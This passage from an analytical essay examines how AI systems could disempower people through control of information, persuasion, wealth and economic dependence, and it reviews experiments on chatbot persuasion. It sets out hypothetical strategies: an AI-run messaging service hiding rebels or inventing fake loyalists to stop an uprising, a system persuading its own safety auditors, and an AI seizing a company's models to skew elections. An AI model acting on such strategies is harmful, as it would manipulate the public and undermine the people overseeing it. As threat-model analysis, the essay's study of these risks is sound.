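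Obedience is therefore poor evidence of support. A government that almost everyone would like to remove can look as secure as a popular one if nobody is willing to act first. People may also hide their opinions, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) mentions this among the proposed explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse surprised so many people.

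The model also suggests why rulers care so much about information. People act on how many others they think have joined, which may differ from the real number. In Granovetter's example, a person will riot once half the crowd does, but gives friends twice as much weight as strangers. Of 100 people, 48 are rioting, including 15 of the person's 20 friends. Counting each friend twice gives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so the person joins even though most of the crowd hasn't.

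The same effect can help a ruler. Suppose the 100 people in the original crowd are at home and learn about one another only through a messaging service that an AI system runs. The system could stop the uprising by hiding the first rebel from the one person with a threshold of 1. Even if everyone else knew about the first rebel, they would not join, because each of them needs at least two people to rebel first.

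If thresholds are proportions, the system could also invent loyal citizens, again without having to threaten anyone. Someone who will join once a quarter of the population has joined would act on learning that 30 out of 100 people had. If the system added 100 fake loyalists, the same person would see 30 out of 200, or 15 percent, and stay at home.

Such precise control would be difficult in practice, because people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which each person's chance of joining rises smoothly as the crowd approaches their threshold, and reaches 50 percent when the crowd gets there. At the main setting, someone with a threshold of 25 percent has about a 1 in 150 chance of joining in any round even if nobody else has. In groups of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve close to Granovetter's tipping point, this randomness raised the share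 of uprisings that spread to nearly everyone from about a quarter to all of them, usually within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable. Randomness could also start an uprising in a group where nobody had a threshold of zero.

So a censor who prevents one first move will soon have to prevent another, at least in a large population that is fairly willing to revolt. But the people in these simulations always knew how many others had joined. A system that controlled the news could hide that number, though it would have to keep hiding it for as long as people wanted to revolt.

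### The objection that power finally rests on force

The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca thought that an organised minority would always rule an unorganised majority. In his 1896 book, published in English as *The Ruling Class*, he argued that a hundred people who act together will defeat a thousand they can deal with one at a time. Someone who rebels alone has this problem. On this view, power comes before consent, because people learn to accept whoever is able to hurt them.

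In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that people have influence because economies and states need their work, but he thinks this account leaves out people's ability to rebel physically. He argues that ordinary people have little influence even now, and that what they have depends roughly on how they could respond if ignored, by voting, striking or revolting. If he is right, people could lose their influence by ceasing to be a threat, whether or not they agreed to it.

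The usual reply is that the people who inflict the violence must themselves be willing. Mosca's hundred can defeat the thousand only because they cooperate with one another. Hume's sultan had to keep the loyalty of his soldiers, and Arendt observed that slaves always outnumbered their masters, who depended on solidarity with one another to rule. Soldiers can also refuse, as when a member of the National Guard threw down his weapon during the 1969 protests over People's Park in Berkeley and shouted that he couldn't stand any more.

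The reply is correct, but it proves less than it might seem to. That Guardsman's refusal led to a psychiatric examination and did not start a mutiny. Soldiers have thresholds too, because one who refuses alone faces punishment, but if half the army refuses, there may be nobody left to punish them. Every soldier could hate the ruler and still fire because each expects the others to fire, and it would be odd to call that cooperation consent.

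Mosca and Mowshowitz therefore give a good reason to doubt that rulers need people's approval. They don't show that rulers can do without people's participation, and Mowshowitz says that power has required human cooperation. The argument that AI could disempower humanity requires only that rulers need participation. An AI system could govern people who disliked it, as long as enough of them kept doing their jobs. Arendt saw one exception to the need for participation. She thought that robot soldiers could allow one man to destroy anyone he pleased without anybody's help.

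### Whose cooperation, and how much

If rulers have always relied on other people to carry out their orders, an AI system's lack of a body doesn't by itself prevent it from ruling. It might not need many people, either. In La Boétie's account, a few hundred well-placed supporters can keep everyone else obedient, and in Weber's, a ruler who controls the payroll can replace officials who object.

Needing people's cooperation does not guarantee that a ruler will treat them well. Mowshowitz points out that many dictators have ruled badly even though they needed their subjects to work and fight. Such a ruler has to keep people alive and productive and avoid provoking a revolt, but can still mistreat them a great deal.

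The premise that ruling people depends on their cooperation also leaves open whether AI systems could obtain it. Hume thought that a class with great wealth but no share in government would find it hard to claim authority, because people are attached to their existing institutions. But if the constitution gave that class even a small share of power, the class could gradually expand its share, as he believed the House of Commons had done. By this reasoning, an AI system that had made a fortune on the stock market would be less likely to gain authority than a poorer one that already drafted the government's budget.

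There may also be no ruler to disobey. When La Boétie told people to stop serving the tyrant, they knew who the tyrant was. Arendt described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", because nobody can answer for what it does and its opponents cannot tell whom to blame. Gradual disempowerment could be like this. People who wanted to withdraw their cooperation might have to give up their bank, their employer and the assistant that organises their day, and each sacrifice would hurt them long before it changed anything. People have often managed to act together in strikes and civil resistance despite such sacrifices, but they usually had an opponent they could name and who still needed their labour.

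## How far AI can persuade people

An AI system might win the cooperation of officials and voters by talking to them. How well this would work depends on what it is trying to achieve. It might try to change people's attitudes, such as whether they support a new nuclear power station, or their behaviour, such as whether they sign a petition. It might also try to form a lasting attachment, so that a person returns every day and would be upset to lose access. Or it might concentrate on one powerful person, such as the minister who decides whether to build the station. Researchers have run large experiments on attitudes and several on behaviour. Most of what they know about attachment comes from observing people who use chatbots, and there is very little evidence about persuading powerful people.

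### Changing attitudes

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, arranged text conversations between 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between these people's average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. It averaged 9.4 points across the conditions tested.

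They also gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The best strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the participant's politics and background added less than half a point. Conversation mattered more. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found little benefit from tailoring, but in its US studies interaction had no clear advantage either. So conversation may help only when the model uses it to give more information.

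The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI tool whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81 percent of them accurate. But for one version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when they told it to concentrate on information. Lying doesn't seem to be why it persuaded people, because when the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

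Chatbots have shifted voters' views of candidates, which people might hold more firmly than opinions about policy. Hause Lin, Rand and others ran experiments during three national elections, published in *Nature* in December 2025, in which they randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. Waldron reports that, two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in earlier elections. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters towards him by 1.5 points according to Waldron, or 2.3 points according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

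The effects were much larger elsewhere. Chatbots moved supporters of the other side by about ten points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. One plausible explanation is that by late 2024 nearly every American had a settled opinion of Trump. Facts mattered here too, since the effect in Poland fell by 78 percent when the researchers stopped the chatbot from citing them. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand told the news agency AFP that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. He added that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

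### Competing with expert persuaders

These experiments compared chatbots with adverts or with no persuasion, so they don't show whether a skilled human could do as well. Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and could not match professional debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and much stronger human opponents. The participants were again in the UK and didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

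The researchers tried hard to help the humans win. They found their best amateurs through a four-round tournament, let the debaters choose the topics, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. After the debaters lost, 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

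| Human persuaders | Average change in attitude, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
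| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the contests with amateurs and debaters, the most persuasive person, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at a human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from 37 per conversation to about 12. Speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The result suggests that the AI had no special insight into people's minds. Its advantage might be smaller in speech, because it couldn't usefully talk faster than people can listen, but the researchers tested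 only text.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt lied to, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. An AI system doesn't need to lie to be persuasive, but it could apparently persuade people effectively with false claims if the truth didn't support its position.

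Most of AI's persuasive effect faded with time. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 they recontacted participants from the contests with experts, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14 percent of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

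### Changing what people do

People can agree with a cause without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the campaign. In the first of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. In the second, which tested other strategies, the increase was 19.7 points.

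In AI conversations about a petition, supplying facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign. A strategy that combined the others, including emotional appeals and help with planning when and how to act, got the most signatures. The researchers suggest that persuading people and mobilising them are different tasks. The AI mostly changed the attitudes of people who had not supported the petition, but it mostly got signatures from people who already did.

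An AI system may not need to convert its opponents to disempower humanity. In Granovetter's model of crowds, a few people who act early can bring in everyone else. A chatbot that persuaded a few sympathisers to act could therefore have a large effect, even if it changed nobody's opinion. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, so the petition results are weak evidence about whether people would strike, disobey an order or break the law for a cause.

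Getting people to give money is a somewhat stronger test of persuasion. In the last of their contests between AI and experts, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

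### What this could do to an election

These effects could matter in an election, but the laboratory figures need adjusting. Imagine a country with ten million voters and two candidates. A chatbot supporting one of them talks to 30 percent of the voters, and 10 percent of those people change their minds, as in Canada and Poland. By polling day, 40 percent of them still hold their new view. The change in the candidate's share of the vote is

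10 points × 0.30 × 0.40 = 1.2 points.

If a persuader moved 120,000 of 10 million votes from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two would change by 2.4 points. A candidate heading for a defeat by 49 percent to 51 would then win by 50.2 to 49.8. A persuader could therefore decide a close election but not a one-sided one.

The result depends heavily on timing. If the conversations took place ten months before the election and only 14 percent of the effect remained, the gain would be about 0.4 points. If they took place the day before and none of the effect had faded, the gain would be 3 points. In the 2025 experiments, the estimated effect of an AI combining every tested technique was 15.9 points. If that AI talked to every voter and the same 40 percent of the effect remained, the gain would be about 6.4 points. That would be enough to win many elections easily, but the winner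 would still have to deal with courts, officials and an opposition that could campaign again.

The most generous assumption is probably that people will be exposed to the persuasion. The researchers paid people to take part, and Rand thinks that getting voters to talk to a political chatbot at all is a high bar. Still, in an evenly divided country, a persuader who could reliably add one point would win most close elections, and over twenty years this might decide who appointed most of the judges and officials. This assumes that opponents never find an answer and that the persuader's influence doesn't need renewing for each election.

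### Lasting attachment

Users who become attached to an AI renew its influence over them each time they return. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of unhealthy influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant from one week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This is much narrower than humanity losing its influence over civilisation, but a society of such people would find it hard to direct its own future.

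Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with people who believed they were victims of a conspiracy. Some people also asked it to write their romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word, and then returned for the next one. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found evidence that users had adopted a false belief or acted on one. In another 0.018 percent, they found evidence that users had acted against their own values, as when people regretted sending a message Claude had written.

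One limitation of these figures is that two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a version of Claude classified the conversations. Another is that the researchers saw only single conversations, so they could miss anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it. They think the true rate of harm is probably higher. Severe distortion was rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the measured rate would produce about 76,000 cases daily.

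Two of the study's findings suggest that this kind of influence will last. In risky conversations, people who were emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority were more likely to show signs of actual harm. Users also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment higher than conversations in general. A company that trains its assistant to please users might therefore unintentionally make it more likely to take over their decisions.

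Users' attachment to an AI model has already affected a company's decision. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5, in ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who said they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o asked them to protest. A regulator who tried to withdraw a dangerous assistant that millions of people loved could face similar pressure, but would have a much stronger reason to resist it than OpenAI, which could easily give users what they wanted.

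### Winning over one powerful person

A persuader who wants a particular decision might need to persuade only the person who makes it. Averages across thousands of strangers are weak evidence of how one minister would respond, because she has advisers, knows the subject and may lose her career if she makes a mistake. In the contests with experts, 48 percent of those who initially opposed a statement supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. Unlike the minister, though, these people risked nothing by changing their minds.

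Suppose, generously, that an AI system had the same 48 percent chance of persuading any official. If a decision needed the agreement of five officials who all opposed it, and each decided independently, the system would have a 0.48⁵, or about 2.5 percent, chance of persuading all five. Now suppose it needed only one of twenty insiders, such as people with a password, who also decided independently. Even with a 5 percent chance of persuading each of them, it would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, chance of persuading at least one.

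Persuasion therefore seems much better suited to finding one willing person than to winning over a group who must all agree. Real officials influence one another, which could help or hurt the AI. A committee might follow a chairman the AI had persuaded, but any of the nineteen people who said no could warn the others. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test, AI agents pressured a real software maintainer, who refused to comply.

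The most important targets of AI persuasion might be the people who check whether AI systems are safe. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the concern that a system with harmful goals could use persuasion to influence its own auditors. These auditors are few, and they spend their working days reading what AI systems write. However, they know that this text might be misleading, while a voter chatting with an AI assistant may not.

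### Whether persuasion could become far stronger

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean persuading people better than any human can, which AI already appears to do in short text conversations between strangers. It can also mean being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Taking over a country by persuasion alone would require something much closer to the second ability, and no experiment has shown AI coming near it.

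Specialised training is one reason to expect large improvements. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose what a small model said. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. Anyone with a fairly ordinary computer could run a model of that size. Existing experiments also probably underestimate AI's influence outside the laboratory, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025), because real exposure is continuous and people may trust AI more when it is part of their everyday tools.

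Making models bigger seems less likely to make them much more persuasive. The same researchers found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. At that rate, doubling their estimated maximum of 15.9 points through size alone would take ten such increases, or ten billion times as much computing power. This extrapolation is crude. Better training could raise the effect much sooner, but people may also have psychological limits that no amount of training can overcome.

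The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason for doubt in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. In his view, they compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is trustworthy, so propaganda mostly succeeds when it tells people what they were already inclined to accept. In the AI experiments, chatbots had their largest effects on people who disagreed with them, which seems to contradict him. But Mercier also thinks that people respond to good arguments, so a polite conversation full of evidence should change their minds. The experiments are harder to reconcile with his view when the evidence was false, because participants rarely noticed.

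Field experiments are another reason for doubt. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact could change minds when it happened long before the election, but the effect faded. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a slightly higher estimate for political advertising, at less than one point. AI might do better, since a ten-minute conversation is different from a leaflet, and AI would remove much of the expense that keeps campaigns from sending human canvassers to everyone on the day before an election. But it would not give voters more time or make them more interested in politics, and so far its effects have faded too.

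People may also resist when they feel someone is trying to control them, which psychologists call reactance. Knowing that the persuader is an AI doesn't seem to protect people much. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and many changed their minds anyway. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of mistaken beliefs about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. An AI system would therefore have a strong reason to seem neutral. It might do better still by influencing what people want before any dispute arises, which Lukes called the third dimension of power.

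The most practical defence against AI persuasion may be to have someone argue for the other side. Vargiu and Nai point out that, outside the laboratory, people hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. If both candidates in the imaginary election had equally good chatbots that reached the same number of voters, the 1.2-point gain would disappear. This defence would not work if people heard from only one assistant, or if one company supplied both campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build the most persuasive systems could influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Such a company, or an AI system that had taken control of its models, could make one candidate's chatbot argue slightly less well than the other's. Outsiders could look for this by giving both chatbots the same task and checking their claims. Lin and others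 did something similar and found that chatbots made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates in all three countries, although the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to the facts.

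## How wealth and economic dependence turn into power

An AI system that could not persuade an official might still pay her, or own something her town needs. A salary would influence her for as long as she received it, whereas the effect of a conversation fades within months. A wealthy person or system can buy help and influence, or withhold something that others need. Either may also be so important to the economy that governments avoid acting against its interests, even if it never asks them for anything.

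### Buying, withholding and frightening investors

The simplest way to turn wealth into power is to buy help. A rich AI system could hire lawyers to win its cases, engineers to build its data centres and lobbyists to talk to ministers. Culpepper and Reinke's *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* uses the term *instrumental power* for the political side of this, which includes lobbying, campaign donations and private access to policymakers. Some of this power works without anyone asking for a favour. An official who hopes for a well-paid job at a bank may go easy on banks, and might do the same for AI-run firms if they offered the best jobs.

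Withholding cooperation is a form of leverage, and how well it works depends on which side can more easily manage without the other. In the 2008 financial crisis, the American and British governments wanted to give their large banks money in exchange for shares. They wanted healthy banks to take part too, so that public money would not go only to the weakest. Healthy banks disliked the idea because the state would become a shareholder and the rescue would damage their reputation. In the United States, all nine of the largest banks took the money, $125 billion in total, whether they needed it or not. In Britain, one large bank ended the industry-wide plan by refusing, and the government put $111 billion into two others.

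American banks spent far more on lobbying and donations, so instrumental power would predict the opposite result. Culpepper and Reinke argue that the British bank had a better *outside option*, meaning what a firm still has if it refuses the deal. It earned most of its revenue abroad, while the American banks depended on the American market, where regulators could hurt their business later. Weak banks had no outside option in either country, and the head of Royal Bank of Scotland reportedly compared his dealings with the government to a drive-by shooting. Similarly, an AI-run firm with customers in fifty countries could refuse one government's terms much more easily than a firm that sold everything at home.

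The political scientist Charles Lindblom described a kind of power that doesn't depend on anyone refusing to cooperate. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) illustrates his 1982 argument with a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Firms would hire fewer people and invest elsewhere, and unemployment would rise, even if each firm was only doing what had become profitable and none meant to punish anyone. A government cannot order people to invest, so it has to offer them good enough reasons, and parties drop many popular ideas before anyone votes on them. Lindblom concluded that no market society can be fully democratic, although he also observed that democracies have arisen only alongside markets.

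AI systems could acquire this power without seeking it. For example, a finance minister might consider a law requiring a human manager to approve every large decision at an AI-run firm. AI systems that invest people's pensions would predict lower profits and sell their shares. If the minister expected this, she might never propose the law, and the systems would have prevented it while trying only to get good returns for pensioners.

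Governments often defy business, however. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, notes that scholars who thought states depended on investors struggled to explain why business so often loses political battles. The outcome depends partly on public attention. In Culpepper's research on the rules that govern companies, business usually got its way, but politicians turned to their constituents once voters cared about an issue (Blavatnik School of Government, *Pepper Culpepper*). Lindblom also thought that business needed governments, according to Marsh, Akram and Birkett (2016) in *The Structural Power of Business*. In his view, governments control policy and have a legitimacy that business lacks, so the two have to negotiate. Culpepper and others have since argued over how to weigh the two sides.

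This suggests that AI-run firms would have the most influence over technical rules that get little attention from voters. Many of the rules that determine how much authority people give to software are of this kind, such as standards for audits and government purchasing.

### Who would hold the money

AI systems generally cannot legally own property. Only a person or a company can hold a bank account or own a shop, so an AI system would have to become rich through one of them.

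Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, provides a small-scale example. By April 2026 it had opened a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and put Luna, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the agent handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. It has made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large orders that the shop did not need. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

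Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and has a motto signed "Luna, Owner", but the legal position is different. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, but that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. At a café Andon Labs also runs, an agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made job offers without human help.

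On RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, AI agents can hire strangers to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains that workers receive cryptocurrency. The Decoder thought the site was probably a joke, and described an offer of $100 to hold up a sign saying an AI had paid for it. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. RentAHuman's page at the startup investor Y Combinator claims that the site now has serious uses, including at a laundromat that an AI system manages. These cases show that agents can already find, interview and pay people. They are very weak evidence that agents can make money, since people supplied the funds and nobody has reported a lasting profit.

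The need for a legal holder may not restrict an AI system much if the holder does whatever the system recommends. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, but a director who signs every document without reading it satisfies that rule. Cryptocurrency weakens the requirement further, because any person or program with the right password-like key can move the money. The key gives control without legal ownership, so a court would not protect an AI system whose coins were stolen.

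Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it. A judge can freeze an account, and a parliament can tax a company or nationalize it. An AI system whose fortune consisted of shares and bank deposits could therefore lose it quickly if officials knew whose money it was and wanted to act. Acting would be harder if taking the system's wealth would hurt other people. If it ran the payroll of half the country's hospitals, for example, freezing its accounts would stop nurses' wages.

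### People whom nobody needs

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose economic power even if no AI system ever became rich, because firms and governments would stop needing them.

They begin by observing that modern economies serve people fairly well. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, and workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for more than a century. People are therefore both the main customers and the main suppliers.

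Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may protect people more than voting or boycotts do. This protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed its people. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A ruler who wanted skilled workers and a willing army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights.

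AI could remove these needs one job at a time, as competition pushes each firm to adopt it. Software is cheap to copy, while each new employee takes years to train and is subject to payroll taxes, safety rules and a minimum wage. Students may stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which would give firms another reason to use AI. Rising pay would be weak evidence that workers will stay needed. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task.

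Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to protect people from another would only move the problem from one to the other. If firms stopped paying wages, for example, the state could tax them and give everyone an income, but citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it. The state would gain leverage over them and lose a reason to listen to them. A state that regulated AI-made films and news to protect its citizens would also gain power over what they saw. Companies that profit from AI could spend money on changing both laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

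Culture might also lose a safeguard. A belief that ruins the people who hold it has usually died out with their communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such a belief even after it stopped attracting human followers.

How bad the result would be depends on whether people stayed prosperous. In relative disempowerment they would, perhaps by living on shares or state payments, but a growing part of the economy would serve purposes that no person had chosen, such as building enormous computing facilities. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, markets might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need, so a country could report record growth while its citizens struggled to buy food.

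The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people whose work is no longer needed would lose their power. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have generous pensions and politicians are afraid to cut them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who pay the taxes, staff the army and expect to grow old themselves. That is a fair answer, but the argument then holds only if AI replaces nearly everyone, including soldiers, which would take machines as well as software. Some critics also doubt that rival institutions would give way so smoothly.

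### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend little on their citizens. Economists use the term *rentier state* for a country that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. The usual reasoning, as Frankel gives it in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, is that a government with oil has less need to raise taxes, and so less need to encourage democracy or private business. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could put every government in this position.

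In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that could replace workers would remove the first reason. Many parents would still want a human teacher, for example, but a government that no longer expected to tax the pupils would have little reason to pay for the school. They think AI would weaken the incentive to look after people more than oil wealth does. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs people as officials and soldiers.

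Countries with similar amounts of oil money have treated their people very differently. The Intelligence Curse draws on work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one man had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on their people when they fear revolt.

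Drago and Laine accept this explanation but find little comfort in it, because a ruler who gives in to a threat can change his mind once it has passed, and AI would help him spot rebels early. They think democracy offers better protection. A study they cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Norway, the best example, gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and its national investment fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

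Their critics can question whether the resource curse holds even for oil states. The economist Paul Krugman calls the idea that natural resources hold countries back "familiar though controversial", and if it is wrong about oil, it is a poor basis for predictions about AI. Even if it is right, the evidence suggests that the curse mainly affects countries whose institutions were already weak when the money arrived. Most of the countries that lead in AI have long had elections, courts and a free press, though China has not. Norway is only a partial test of whether strong institutions are enough. Norwegians still do most of the country's work and pay much of the other 70 percent of its government's revenue, so the government has always depended on them.

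The argument also assumes that a few companies will own the most valuable AI. If many firms sold systems of similar quality, competition would push prices down, and much of the benefit would go to customers. This may be the more important assumption, because a government cannot fund itself from an industry that makes little profit. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a world in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions. He treats this as a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome, and allows that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

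### Whether trade takes power away

Depending on others is normal and often makes people better off, so Bales argues that a rich AI system would not have to harm anyone. He writes that it could employ people, and that the jobs might help them live as they wished. To guard against threats from people, it might only need to keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now.

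This could still count as domination under Bales's account, which draws on two views from the philosopher Amy Allen. On the first, power over people dominates them unless whoever holds it uses it in order to benefit them. On the second, it doesn't dominate them as long as they do benefit, whatever the holder intends. A well-paid employee of a selfish AI system is therefore dominated on the first view, which Bales prefers, but not on the second.

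Bales also considers whether trade would keep the peace. The evidence he cites is mixed. Trade between two countries seems to make war between them less likely, but trade with many partners can make war more likely because a country then depends less on any one of them. He suggests that trade with AI might therefore do most for peace if there were only one advanced AI system. But a single system could also exploit its customers most easily, because they would have nobody else to buy from.

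A series of trades can leave one side unable to stop trading, even if each trade benefits both sides. Suppose an AI-run company offers a farming town food at half the usual price, and every household saves money each week. Fifteen years later, there are houses on the fields, and hardly anyone under forty knows how to grow wheat. The town is richer than it would have been, but it no longer has a good alternative to the company's food, so the company can make demands that the town would have rejected when the trade began. Creditors and trading companies have sometimes used this kind of dependence to gain governing power.

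Bales's objection is strongest where several companies compete to feed the town, or where the company needs the town's labour as much as the town needs its food. It is weak where the only supplier could easily find other customers. Economic power therefore disempowers people only under some conditions, and the most important factor is how much they would lose by ending the trade.

### The cost of switching off

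Imagine a government that fears AI-run firms will cause a disaster and is deciding whether to shut them down. Let p be the probability of disaster if the firms keep running, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of shutting them down. If shutting down would certainly prevent the disaster, it is worth doing when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

Suppose the disaster would cost the equivalent of ten years of national output, and a shutdown would cost the firms' share of output until other people could replace it. A country that has used AI for only a little of its work still has trained staff and spare buildings, so it might need one year. A country that has relied on AI for most of its work would have to train people almost from scratch. The replacement times below are guesses, chosen only to show how the calculation works.

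| Share of output from AI-run firms | Years to replace it | Cost of shutdown, in years of national output | Probability of disaster that justifies shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | above 0.5% |
| 30% | 3 | 0.9 | above 9% |
| 70% | 8 | 5.6 | above 56% |

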